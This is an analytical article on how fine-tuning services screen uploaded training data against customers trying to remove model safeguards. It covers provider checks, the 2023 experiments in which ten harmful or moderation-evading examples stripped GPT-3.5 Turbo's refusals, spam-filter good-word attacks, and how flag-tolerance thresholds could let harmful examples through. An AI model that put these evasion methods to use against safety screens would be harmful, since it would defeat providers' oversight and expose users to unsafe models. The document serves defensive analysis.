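# Screening uploaded fine-tuning data against adaptive adversaries

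## Fine-tuning services and why their training data is screened

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained language model on a smaller set of examples, so that it does one task better or answers in a particular style. Several companies sell this as a fine-tuning service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains one of its models on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet. The same process can teach a model to help with malware or fraud, so companies check each fine-tuning job before they let the customer use the model. Together, these checks form the screen. Some customers try to get harmful data past the screen and learn from each attempt.

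### From uploaded file to hosted model

A training example is a short conversation that goes the way the customer wants. It usually contains a system message (standing instructions to the model), a user's message, and the answer the model should learn to give. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* is for a factual but sarcastic chatbot. A user asks who discovered Antarctica, and the answer names Fabian Gottlieb von Bellingshausen and Mikhail Lazarev, then adds a complaint that every school teaches this. Each example takes up one line of a text file. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50 well-made ones, while Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands for good results.

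Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Google Cloud describes the aim as minimising the difference between the model's predictions and the customer's labelled answers. In symbols, if example *i* has system message $s_i$, user message $u_i$ and answer $a_i$, and the original weights are $\theta$, training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

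$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where *m* is the number of examples and *p* the probability that the model gives that answer. The formula has no term for whether an answer is harmful. Training raises the probability of whatever answers the file contains, and a provider that cares about the difference has to look for it separately.

On Microsoft's service, the customer starts a job by picking a base model and uploading a training file. Automatic checks confirm the file's format, encoding and size, which must be under 512 megabytes. The job may wait in a queue, and training then takes minutes to hours. Microsoft also scans the file for harmful content and tests the trained model before deployment. The customer then deploys the model and pays an hourly hosting fee, even if no one uses it. The customer receives a name for calling the model but never its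 weights. *Surgery*, a 2026 paper on defending such services, places the whole responsibility for the model's safety on the provider, because the provider both trains and hosts it.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will take no new jobs from existing customers from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Google still offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models, as described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a fine-tuning service for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that more than 20 models have been added to the original 14. On Tinker, the customer's own code directs the training step by step, so the provider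 may have no finished file to inspect before training starts.

### Who uploads the data

Most of the data a screen has to let through is presumably for ordinary business uses. Microsoft reports that Docusign, the electronic-signature company, cut its cost per document by more than half with fine-tuned models. Thinking Machines Lab lists customers' models for financial judgment, hardware design and audio analysis.

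Legitimate training data can look harmful; a model meant to recognise violent text, for example, has to see some. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because the screen had flagged some of the data for violence. Her organisation needed those examples for its classifier, and she asked whether it could adjust the check. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained on questions about analysing data and plans for answering them had failed OpenAI's safety test, and that an earlier dataset that had once passed now failed too. A reply announced an update to stop this happening again. Both stories rest on the customers' own accounts, but they show that a wrong rejection leaves a customer who has done nothing wrong with no obvious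 way to fix the file.

Other customers do damage without meaning to. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on another defence, allows for users who add harmful data "intentionally or unintentionally", and a large file of old customer messages could easily contain some. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when every example is harmless. For example, a company might fine-tune a chatbot for high-school students and trust the original model's safety training to survive. If it does not, the company may find out when a student receives a harmful response.

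A customer who intends misuse wants a capable hosted model that no longer refuses, but has less access than someone who holds the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this attacker as someone who can only upload data and observe outputs.

A provider can inspect files, models and accounts, but not a customer's intent. This makes it hard to treat customers who weaken a model by accident differently from those who do it on purpose. A detailed explanation of why a job failed would help a well-meaning customer fix the problem, but it would also help an attacker get past the screen.

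### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this a recognised problem with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, through OpenAI's public service, and also fine-tuned Meta's downloadable Llama-2-7b-Chat. To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful-answer rate is the share that received a 5.

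Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, each pairing a harmful request with an answer that complied, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Using a hundred examples raised the rate only slightly further, to 91.8%. The model had largely stopped refusing harmful requests rather than memorising the ten answers, since none of the test instructions appeared in the training data.

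Qi and colleagues then tried data without openly harmful content. They designed one set of ten examples to pass moderation. Two other sets, Alpaca and Dolly, are standard public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten examples designed to pass moderation (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
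| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system message.)

Microsoft tells customers in its guide that ten examples are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably. That is probably true for teaching a model a new skill, but it is wrong about refusals. According to the researchers' policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the training seems to remove the guardrails on abilities the model already had rather than add new harmful ones. Removing guardrails may take less data than teaching new abilities.

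OpenAI was already moderating uploads in 2023, but its check flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples. The company's separate public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, with a usage policy and a grading scale in its prompt, gave all 100 the worst score. A better classifier would therefore have stopped the openly harmful examples, but not the ten designed to pass moderation, which neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged.

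Qi and colleagues also tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data instead of filtering out the harmful ones. Mixing 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones lowered the harmful-answer rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still far higher than before fine-tuning.

Deliberate fine-tuning attacks still work well on newer models. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used OpenAI's service to reproduce eight published attacks on models that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and all eight got past the existing defences. Microsoft (2026) likewise concluded from experiments on 15 downloadable language models that small amounts of data can shift a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful.

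It is less settled how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards by accident. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), Li and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless data from standard collections weakened safeguards, and they saw the same effect in their own tests of safety-trained models. But in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues found the effect "comparatively modest" when they trained three newer small models on harmless datasets from earlier work. The 31.8% in the table comes from one 2023 model and is a poor guide to how much a careless customer would weaken a current model's safeguards.

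Providers have extended their screening since 2023, and some now test the trained model as well as the file.

### Measuring a screen

Egler and colleagues built a detector that investigates a whole fine-tuning job, and ran it 160 times on malicious jobs and 100 times on legitimate ones. At its best setting, it flagged about 90 of the malicious runs, a detection rate of 56.2%, and wrongly flagged one of the legitimate runs, a false positive rate of 1%. A provider that lowers the threshold for raising an alarm catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more customers' legitimate jobs.

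Neither rate tells a provider how far to trust an alarm. For that it needs the base rate, the share of all submissions that are malicious. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flagged jobs that really are malicious is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

Suppose one job in a thousand is malicious and Egler and colleagues' rates hold for a real service. Out of 100,000 jobs, the detector flags 56 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones, so about one flagged job in nineteen is malicious. If one job in ten were malicious, the same detector would be right about 86% of the jobs it flags. The true base rate for fine-tuning services does not appear to be public, so it is hard to say whether a 1% false positive rate is low enough.

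An adaptive adversary learns how a screen behaves and changes what they submit in response. For example, a customer whose upload is rejected might rework the data and submit it again. Legitimate customers mostly do not do this, so a provider can measure its false positive rate on last month's jobs and expect it to stay roughly the same. The provider cannot expect the same of its detection rate, because attackers can stop using the attacks that were in the test.

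Detectors also differ in how much data they evaluate at once. Example-level detection evaluates each training example alone, which is enough to catch one in which a user asks for working malware and the answer supplies it. Dataset-level detection evaluates an upload, or several related uploads, as a whole. It is needed when each example would pass by itself and the problem is visible only across hundreds of them. Egler and colleagues chose such attacks for their test because a filter that checks one example at a time misses them.

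### The precedent in spam and malware

Spam filters classify mail by its wording, links and sender, and malware detectors classify software by its code or by what it does when run. Most classifiers, such as those that read handwritten digits, don't face people trying to evade them. But spammers and malware writers have been rewriting their work to get past filters for more than two decades, and no other field has so long a record of how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Fine-tuning screens also face people who want their inputs misclassified, and Qi and colleagues expected the same "cat-and-mouse game" to follow. The comparison is imperfect because a spam message must eventually show its offer to a human reader, whereas a training file does harm only through the model trained on it.

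### The parts of a screen

Screening starts with a moderation classifier, a model that scores each training example separately for prohibited content. Dataset-level checks look for patterns that appear only across the whole upload or related uploads. The provider can also run a post-training test, questioning the new model for harmful behaviour before releasing it. Another option is an auditing agent, a language model with tools that examines the data and the trained model together and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. Egler and colleagues built one such agent.

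In addition to these checks, a provider sets account rules that determine who may submit a job, what a rejected customer can learn, and how difficult or expensive it is to try again. Because uploads and attacks change over time, the provider also has to keep retraining its classifiers and testing them against people who are trying to evade them.

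## What providers check and what they disclose

Microsoft and OpenAI both scan the customer's file before fine-tuning starts, then test the trained model before the customer can use it. The table compares these checks, as described in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* and the companies' messages to customers.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
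| Before training | Scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm | Scans the training and test files for breaches of its usage policies |
| After training | Simulates conversations with the model and scores them for the same four harms | Tests the model in 13 categories |
| What a rejected customer learns | The categories of harm, at either stage | For a file, only that it broke the policies; for a model, the categories it failed |
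| Charges | None if the job fails either check | None for time spent on safety tests |
| Who may submit a job | Customers with an Azure subscription, a project and the right user role | Only organisations that have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days; nobody from 6 January 2027 |

Both companies set their own thresholds, and neither gives the values in these guides. Microsoft fails data above a "specified severity level" and models that give harmful answers at more than "an acceptable rate". OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its answers fail in any one category. The guides name the kinds of content the companies look for, but they don't give detection rates or false positive rates.

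### Microsoft

When Microsoft announced checks on training data and on the trained model's outputs for GPT-4 fine-tuning, one of its stated aims was to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models. Microsoft still describes both checks in the April 2026 version of its transparency note, a public account of its models' capabilities and limitations, with thresholds that customers cannot change.

That last rule applies even to customers who have Microsoft's approval to change the content filters that act on a model in use. Ayala, whose organisation needed violent examples for its classifier, had this approval, but her job still failed the check. The message she quoted gave a count of 70 for violence in the validation file, the examples a customer sets aside to measure how training is going, so Microsoft scans that file as well.

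Microsoft's four categories don't cover some of the misuse that screening is meant to stop. A model trained to write malware or fake invoices might never produce anything violent, sexual, hateful or related to self-harm. Microsoft may look for such uses too, but it doesn't list them in its documented categories for either check.

It does run at least one check outside the four, for CAPTCHAs. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether the threshold for CAPTCHAs had changed that month. A moderator answered that OpenAI had "likely" made its detection stricter. The moderator seems to have been guessing, which suggests that even people who answer customers' questions do not always know when a rule changes.

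Microsoft's safety evaluation after training follows the approach it uses for its base models. A customer can pause a job and deploy the partly trained model, but Microsoft runs the safety evaluation on it first. OpenAI also screens paused models. Without this rule, customers could avoid the evaluation by deploying a model before training finished.

As of November 2025, Microsoft did not charge for a job that failed either check. This is fair to customers whose data is wrongly rejected, but it also makes failed attempts cheap for an adversary.

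Microsoft says it does not store training data for these evaluations. In the May 2026 version of its privacy documentation, it adds that it logs only the verdict on the trained model, "deployable or not deployable". The uploaded file stays in the customer's storage until the customer deletes it. If Microsoft keeps nothing else, it can count an account's failed models but may have no copy of an earlier rejected file to compare with a new upload, which would make it difficult to judge related uploads together.

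Once a fine-tuned model is in use, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time, as it does for its other models. A separate system looks for patterns that suggest repeated abuse. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by language models and then, where necessary, by Microsoft employees. Customers with special approval can opt out of human review and the related data storage, although automated review may continue. If that review finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict or suspend the account. A customer whose malicious model passes both earlier checks can therefore still be caught while using it.

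Getting access to fine-tuning is fairly simple. Microsoft asks for a project on its Foundry platform, a user role that permits fine-tuning, and an Azure subscription, which a customer can open for free.

### OpenAI

OpenAI starts screening a file when the customer starts a job, not when they upload it. Large files take longer, and a file that has passed can be reused without delay. If the file fails, the customer receives a standard message, quoted in full by a customer in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The message gives two possible reasons: the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it is meant to produce model outputs that violate them. The customer is not told which reason applied.

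The words "too many" imply that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples. That would let a company use old customer messages that include a few insults. It is also risky, because ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in the 2023 experiments. The risk depends on how serious each bad example is and whether OpenAI counts them or measures their share of the file, but the message doesn't include these details. The second ground is potentially broader, since it could cover a file whose examples are all acceptable but whose intended result is not.

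OpenAI tests the trained model in 13 categories, which cover a wider range of harms than Microsoft's four. They include hate, harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content, with a separate category for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI also tests for advice on committing illicit acts, praise or assistance for prohibited ideologies, and the release of sensitive data. Malware and fraud have no category of their own but would probably fall under illicit acts.

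A customer whose model fails can see the results for each category, and OpenAI suggests using them to decide what to fix in the training data. These results help both honest customers and attackers far more than the message about a rejected file does.

The guide that lists these categories covers reinforcement fine-tuning, a different method from the one described so far. The customer supplies questions and a grader, which scores the model's answers. The model tries several answers to each question, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The file doesn't have to contain the answers the model will learn to give, so reviewers can learn less about the result from reading it, and the test after training matters more. OpenAI appears to test models trained on fixed answers too, because the customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* was training GPT-4.1 mini, which does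 not support reinforcement fine-tuning.

OpenAI bills a reinforcement job for time in the training loop and for the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes. A rejected file should cost nothing, because training never starts. A model that fails the later tests has already used training time, and the guide does not promise, as Microsoft does, to waive the charge.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so it will soon have no new jobs to run these checks on. Since 2 July 2026, it has refused jobs even from existing customers unless they have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI lists the closure dates but gives no reason.

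OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for o4-mini, the only model that supported reinforcement fine-tuning. Other fine-tuned models stay available for now, so a harmful one that passed the screen can keep running after the fine-tuning service closes, unless OpenAI notices how its owner uses it.

### Services for open-weight models

Companies that fine-tune open-weight models have a weaker reason to screen, because a customer they turn away can download the same model and train it elsewhere. They also compete partly on privacy, and some of the privacy protections they offer would make screening harder.

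Fireworks' *Secure Training* sets out three arrangements:

- The customer uploads a dataset to storage that Fireworks manages and can delete it as soon as the job ends.
- The dataset stays in the customer's own cloud storage, and Fireworks reads it there during training without keeping a copy.
- The customer's own program converts the text into tokens and sends them in batches. Fireworks never receives the original file and does not keep the batches as a dataset.

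Under all three, Fireworks keeps logs and intermediate versions of the model for 30 days, unless the customer asks it to delete them sooner. When a customer uses the finished model, Fireworks does not write prompts or answers to permanent storage by default.

Sending tokens does not hide the content, because a provider can turn them back into text. Fireworks could in principle check each batch as it arrived, but if the hundredth batch looked suspicious, it could not go back and reread the first 99. The guide is about privacy, so it is not evidence of whether Fireworks screens content. The company may do so under any of these arrangements.

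Tinker, where the customer's code also directs the training, raises the same difficulty. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review, so it can inspect almost anything on the service but does not commit to inspecting a particular job. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated in July, adds conditions for the company's own models, both on Tinker and when someone downloads the weights. The company has no service through which it can monitor the use of downloaded weights, so there the policy works mainly as a legal threat.

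Short training jobs also leave little time for a human reviewer. Together AI estimates that its introductory example, which trains a small open-weight model, takes 20 to 40 minutes from start to finish, and any check on a job like that has to fit into the same time.

### Customers' reports of wrongful rejection

OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint, separate from its fine-tuning screen, that scores text and images for harmful content. Some customers use it to clean their data before uploading, but OpenAI still rejects their files. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* reports that the endpoint flagged none of the training samples. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer removed every flagged sample and was still blocked, although someone replied that removing samples flagged in any category had solved the problem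 for them. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* applied a very strict cut-off of 0.001 to the endpoint's scores, and none exceeded it.

Some of these rejections may have been correct. The public moderation tool missed most of the openly harmful examples in the 2023 experiments, so passing it was weak evidence that a file was safe. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind it, and the current version may be better. It also makes sense for the screen to differ from the public tool, because if the two always agreed, an attacker could test a file for free before uploading it.

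The same mismatch appears between companies. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) cleaned a dataset with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, but Microsoft still rejected it for violence. The data included dialogue from films and television. The case is weaker evidence about Microsoft's accuracy than he supposed, because of how he cleaned the data. The script he posted defines a strict threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, so it removed only what the endpoint flagged at its normal setting. It also scored each message separately, so it could miss a conversation that was violent only when read as a whole.

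Other complaints are about inconsistency. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* could train GPT-3.5 on the same dataset that OpenAI rejected for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. An academic who was classifying political discourse, some of it crude, reported in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* that the task had run on GPT-3.5 but OpenAI blocked it for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI may screen more capable models more strictly, which would be sensible if they can do more harm. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, however, a user reported that OpenAI was blocking nearly all jobs even though earlier jobs had used the same data without trouble. Stricter screening of more capable models would not explain this unless the screen had changed in between.

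Customers also object that they cannot tell what to fix. *Fine tuning is almost impossible* is a complaint from a customer who did not learn which line was at fault or why, and had resorted to trial uploads to find out. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff explained that the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was making them more specific. This person also acknowledged that the system sometimes blocks images incorrectly, and looked up the customer's job by hand to identify the images at fault.

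Forum posts cannot show how common wrongful rejections are. Customers whose jobs run smoothly have little reason to post, outsiders cannot inspect the files, and someone planning misuse could write the same complaint as an honest customer. The posts do show that people who describe ordinary projects revise and resubmit their data after a rejection. A provider that treated every repeated attempt as a sign of an attack would probably punish some of these people.

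## Classifying each training example on its own

Many of the rejections in those forum posts probably came from a moderation classifier, which scores each training example separately. Statistical spam filters, which have been used for more than twenty years, similarly score each email by the words in it. They are simple enough to work through by hand, and by 2004 researchers were measuring how easily spammers could get past them.

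### How a spam filter adds up evidence

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started with hand-written rules. A rule that flagged every email containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

Graham had better results when he let a program count the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. The program uses these counts to estimate the probability that an email containing a given word is spam. A word that has appeared only in spam gets 0.99, and a word that has appeared only in legitimate mail gets 0.01. Graham doubled the counts for legitimate mail because losing a real message is worse than receiving spam. For each new email, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines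 those probabilities. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages.

Statisticians call this method naive Bayes. It is naive because it treats each word as independent evidence, although some words tend to appear together. This assumption lets the filter add up the evidence, once it has converted each probability to log-odds. If $p_i$ is the spam probability of word *i*, the total is

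$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{15} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Words with a probability above 0.5 raise the total and words below 0.5 lower it. A total of *L* corresponds to a spam probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$. Graham's filter blocks an email when this probability exceeds 0.9, which means a total above 2.20.

Graham lists the fifteen words that decided one borderline case. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each have a spam probability of 0.99 and contribute +4.60. "Shortest" and "mandatory" each have a probability of about 0.05 and contribute −3.00. Seven words raise the score by a total of 21.51, and the other eight lower it by 19.28. The result is +2.23, a spam probability of 90%, so the filter only just blocks the message.

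Adding the ordinary word "describe" would have got the spam past the filter, without the spammer removing any suspicious words. "Describe" had a probability of 0.01 in Graham's database because it had not appeared in any of his 4,000 spams. It would have contributed −4.60 to the total and replaced "valuable" (+1.54), the weakest of the fifteen words. The total would have fallen to −3.91, and the spam probability from 90% to 2%. A word equally common in spam and legitimate mail would have changed nothing, because it would not have been among the fifteen.

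A spammer could not look up Graham's word counts, and the words that suggest a message is innocent differ from person to person. One spam got past his filter because it happened to mention several programming languages and the name of a friend. Graham recommended giving each user a separate filter, partly so that spammers could not tune their messages against a single one.

### Good-word attacks

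Spammers were already padding their messages with random words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews the early research on whether this worked, including Graham-Cumming's own 2004 tests on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter. When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then simulated a spammer who got feedback from a remote image that showed when a message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the words that had worked. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past the filter. He considered this attack impractical, and a user could prevent it by turning off remote images.

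Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, with a short advertisement for a spyware remover. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections, while CRM114 learned only from the ones it got wrong. They then made 1,000 versions of the advertisement for each number of added words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also classify a message as "unsure", did much worse when the added words came from a list of common English words:

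| Common words added | Classified as spam | Unsure | Classified as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 772 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Random dictionary words were less effective, and even adding 400 of them got only 858 of the 1,000 versions through. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped the filter a little, but 735 versions still passed as legitimate with 100 common words added, and all of them passed with 200.

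A weakness of this experiment, Graham-Cumming notes, is that the test messages had very little header information, which most filters rely on. The filter's training data also mattered, as Meyer reported to the SpamBayes developers in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004). When he trained SpamBayes on public collections, 781 of 1,000 versions with 100 added common words passed as legitimate. None passed when he trained it on his own mail, even with 400 added words, although many were classified as unsure.

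Meyer's result supports Graham's case for personal filters, but a provider that screens training data can't easily follow that advice. It presumably uses one classifier for many customers, just as an organisation installs one spam filter for all its staff. Wittel and Wu considered such shared filters easier to attack.

The largest of these early studies, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, then tested them on 10,000 later messages. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, or maxent. Like naive Bayes, maxent gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, but its weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With both filters set to a false positive rate of 10%, maxent missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

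Lowd and Meek then worked out how many added words would get half the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, perhaps because so many spammers were already using them. Words common in news articles or everyday English but rare in spam worked much better. An attacker who could also send test messages to the filter needed even fewer words.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
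|---|---|---|
| From public texts, with no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| By testing until enough good words turned up | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| By testing to find the best words | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

The more accurate filter was therefore easier to defeat if the attacker could test it. Maxent had given some words very large weights, and these were the words most useful to an attacker. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. A provider that chooses a moderation classifier by its accuracy on a fixed test could likewise choose one that is easier to defeat, because such a test contains no examples from someone who has studied the classifier.

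When up to 100 of the best words were added to each spam message, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maxent blocked more than 99% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on messages that included altered spam, and each blocked about as much as it had before the attack. However, the attacker kept using the same list of words. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain it faster than spammers could find new words.

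Malware writers can pad their files in a similar way. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that appending text to the end of a malicious program is much easier than changing the calls it makes to the operating system. A detector that gives weight to such text is easier to fool than one that relies on what the program does.

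### Neural classifiers and language-model judges

A modern moderation classifier doesn't keep a list of word probabilities. It is usually a neural network that converts the whole text into a long list of numbers, $h(x)$, which depend on the words and their context. For each category of harm *c*, it then calculates a score such as

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c)}}$$

where the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training on labelled examples. This last step is a weighted sum, as in the maxent filter. The improvement comes from $h(x)$. A naive Bayes filter gives "kill" the same weight in a threat as in an instruction to kill a computer process, while a neural network can learn the difference. Padding a text with innocent words should also work less well, though a network can still give too much weight to features that have little to do with harm.

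Microsoft bases its fine-tuning checks on its content filter, which uses neural classifiers to grade text as safe, low, medium or high in each of the company's four harm categories. The provider still has to decide which grade is serious enough to flag.

The alternative is to use a language model as a judge. The provider gives it a written policy, a grading scale and the training example, and asks for a score. Microsoft uses language models this way to evaluate the severity of harmful content in AI responses. A provider can change a judge's criteria by rewriting its instructions, whereas changing a classifier's criteria requires new labelled data. Running a large model on every line of a large file costs more, but the extra cost can be worthwhile. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 caught far more of the openly harmful examples than OpenAI's moderation tool did.

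The result also depends on which part of the example the provider scores. A request for working malware looks alarming by itself, but if the answer refuses, the example as a whole teaches the model to refuse. If the answer is a block of code with no explanation, the code may look innocent without the request. The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* joined all the messages in each example before scoring them, while Cohen scored each message separately. The two methods could give different results for the same file, even with the same classifier.

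### From flagged examples to a rejected file

The provider must then turn thousands of scores into one decision. The simplest rule would be to reject any file with a flagged example, but this would tend to reject large files even from honest customers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate examples, and its errors are independent. A file of 50 legitimate examples would pass about 60% of the time. A file of 1,000 would pass with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

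A provider therefore needs to tolerate some flagged examples. The provider can limit the number of flagged examples, which favours small files, or their share of the file, which lets a large file contain more of them. Microsoft evaluates AI systems using a share called the "defect rate", which is the percentage of items in a test dataset that exceed a chosen severity.

For images, Microsoft has used a fixed limit on the number of skipped examples. Hassan K (2025) posted an error message from a job that failed because it exceeded the limit of 200. Microsoft had skipped 889 files because it did not recognise them as images, 35 because they were too large, and another 138 because they supposedly contained CAPTCHAs, faces or people. The customer said that the pictures were engineering documents and photographs of equipment, and that they opened normally. The job would have passed if the limit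 covered only the 138 examples flagged for prohibited content.

OpenAI appears to use two levels of severity for images. According to the apparent staff member in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, OpenAI leaves some unsuitable examples out of training, but blocks the whole file if it finds outright violations. Leaving examples out disrupts customers less than rejecting every imperfect file, but it can still cause problems for them. The academic in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* objected to removing flagged examples because the resulting model would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

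Any tolerance for flagged examples can also let an attacker include harmful ones. Suppose the provider accepts files with up to 2% of their examples flagged. An honest file of 1,000 examples, with about ten false alarms, would almost always pass. Most such files would still pass if ten of the legitimate examples were replaced with openly harmful ones. Ten harmful examples may do less damage among hundreds of harmless ones than by themselves, but a small share can be enough. One of the attacks that Egler and colleagues reproduced used a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial.

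The calculation also overstates how well the classifier would perform, because the classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it tends to misjudge examples about a particular subject, it may wrongly flag much of any dataset on that subject.

### What OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged

Egler and colleagues ran their attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, using its latest model at the time. The endpoint flagged no examples in most of them. The two datasets with the most flags both contained material from HelpSteer, a public collection of questions and answers that Nvidia compiled to train more helpful models. The endpoint flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer itself, including a passage about why people fear death without knowing what it is.

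In the dataset that was 1% adversarial, every flagged example came from HelpSteer, the legitimate dataset that supplied the other 99%. A provider that rejected the file because of these flags would have been right only by coincidence, and would have rejected HelpSteer too. To accept HelpSteer, a provider would have to tolerate flags on more than a tenth of a file's examples. Unless it also considered severity, it would then accept a file in which one example in ten was openly harmful.

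Eight attacks are too few to estimate how often the endpoint would miss malicious data on a real service, especially since Egler and colleagues specifically chose attacks in which each example looked harmless. The comparison does show that a dataset with more flagged examples is not necessarily more dangerous.

It also adds to the evidence that OpenAI's fine-tuning screen differs from its public endpoint. Egler and colleagues trained models on both HelpSteer and the mixed dataset through OpenAI's service, so the screen accepted data that the endpoint flagged heavily. Conversely, it rejected customers' files that the endpoint had passed. The two systems may once have been more similar, because a student in *Mental health training data warning* quotes an older rejection message that attributes the flagged examples to the moderation endpoint.

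### Why harmless text can train a harmful model

A moderation classifier scores how harmful a text looks, while the provider wants to know how training on it will change the model. These can differ widely, unlike in spam filtering, where a message without a sales pitch does little harm.

This explains why classifiers flag useful data. The student whose file failed OpenAI's check had about 800 examples, each with a person's post about their mental health as the input and a label for the underlying cause as the answer. Because the posts contained distressing language, a classifier that scores the whole example can reasonably flag it, even though a model that learns to produce the labels does not learn to write such posts.

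The academic studying political discourse had a similar problem. OpenAI rejected his own data and then SemEval 2018, which he described as a public benchmark for identifying people's positions from their tweets. Most rejected files are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the provider was right, but anyone can inspect a public benchmark. He said it contained offensive language but was mostly short political statements. If he formatted it for classification, as his project suggests, the rejection was probably a mistake.

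The opposite error is to pass examples that each look harmless but together weaken the model's refusals when it is trained on them. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets had this effect, as did ten examples specially designed by Qi and colleagues. Even a very accurate classifier may pass such examples, because each may be harmless by any reasonable standard.

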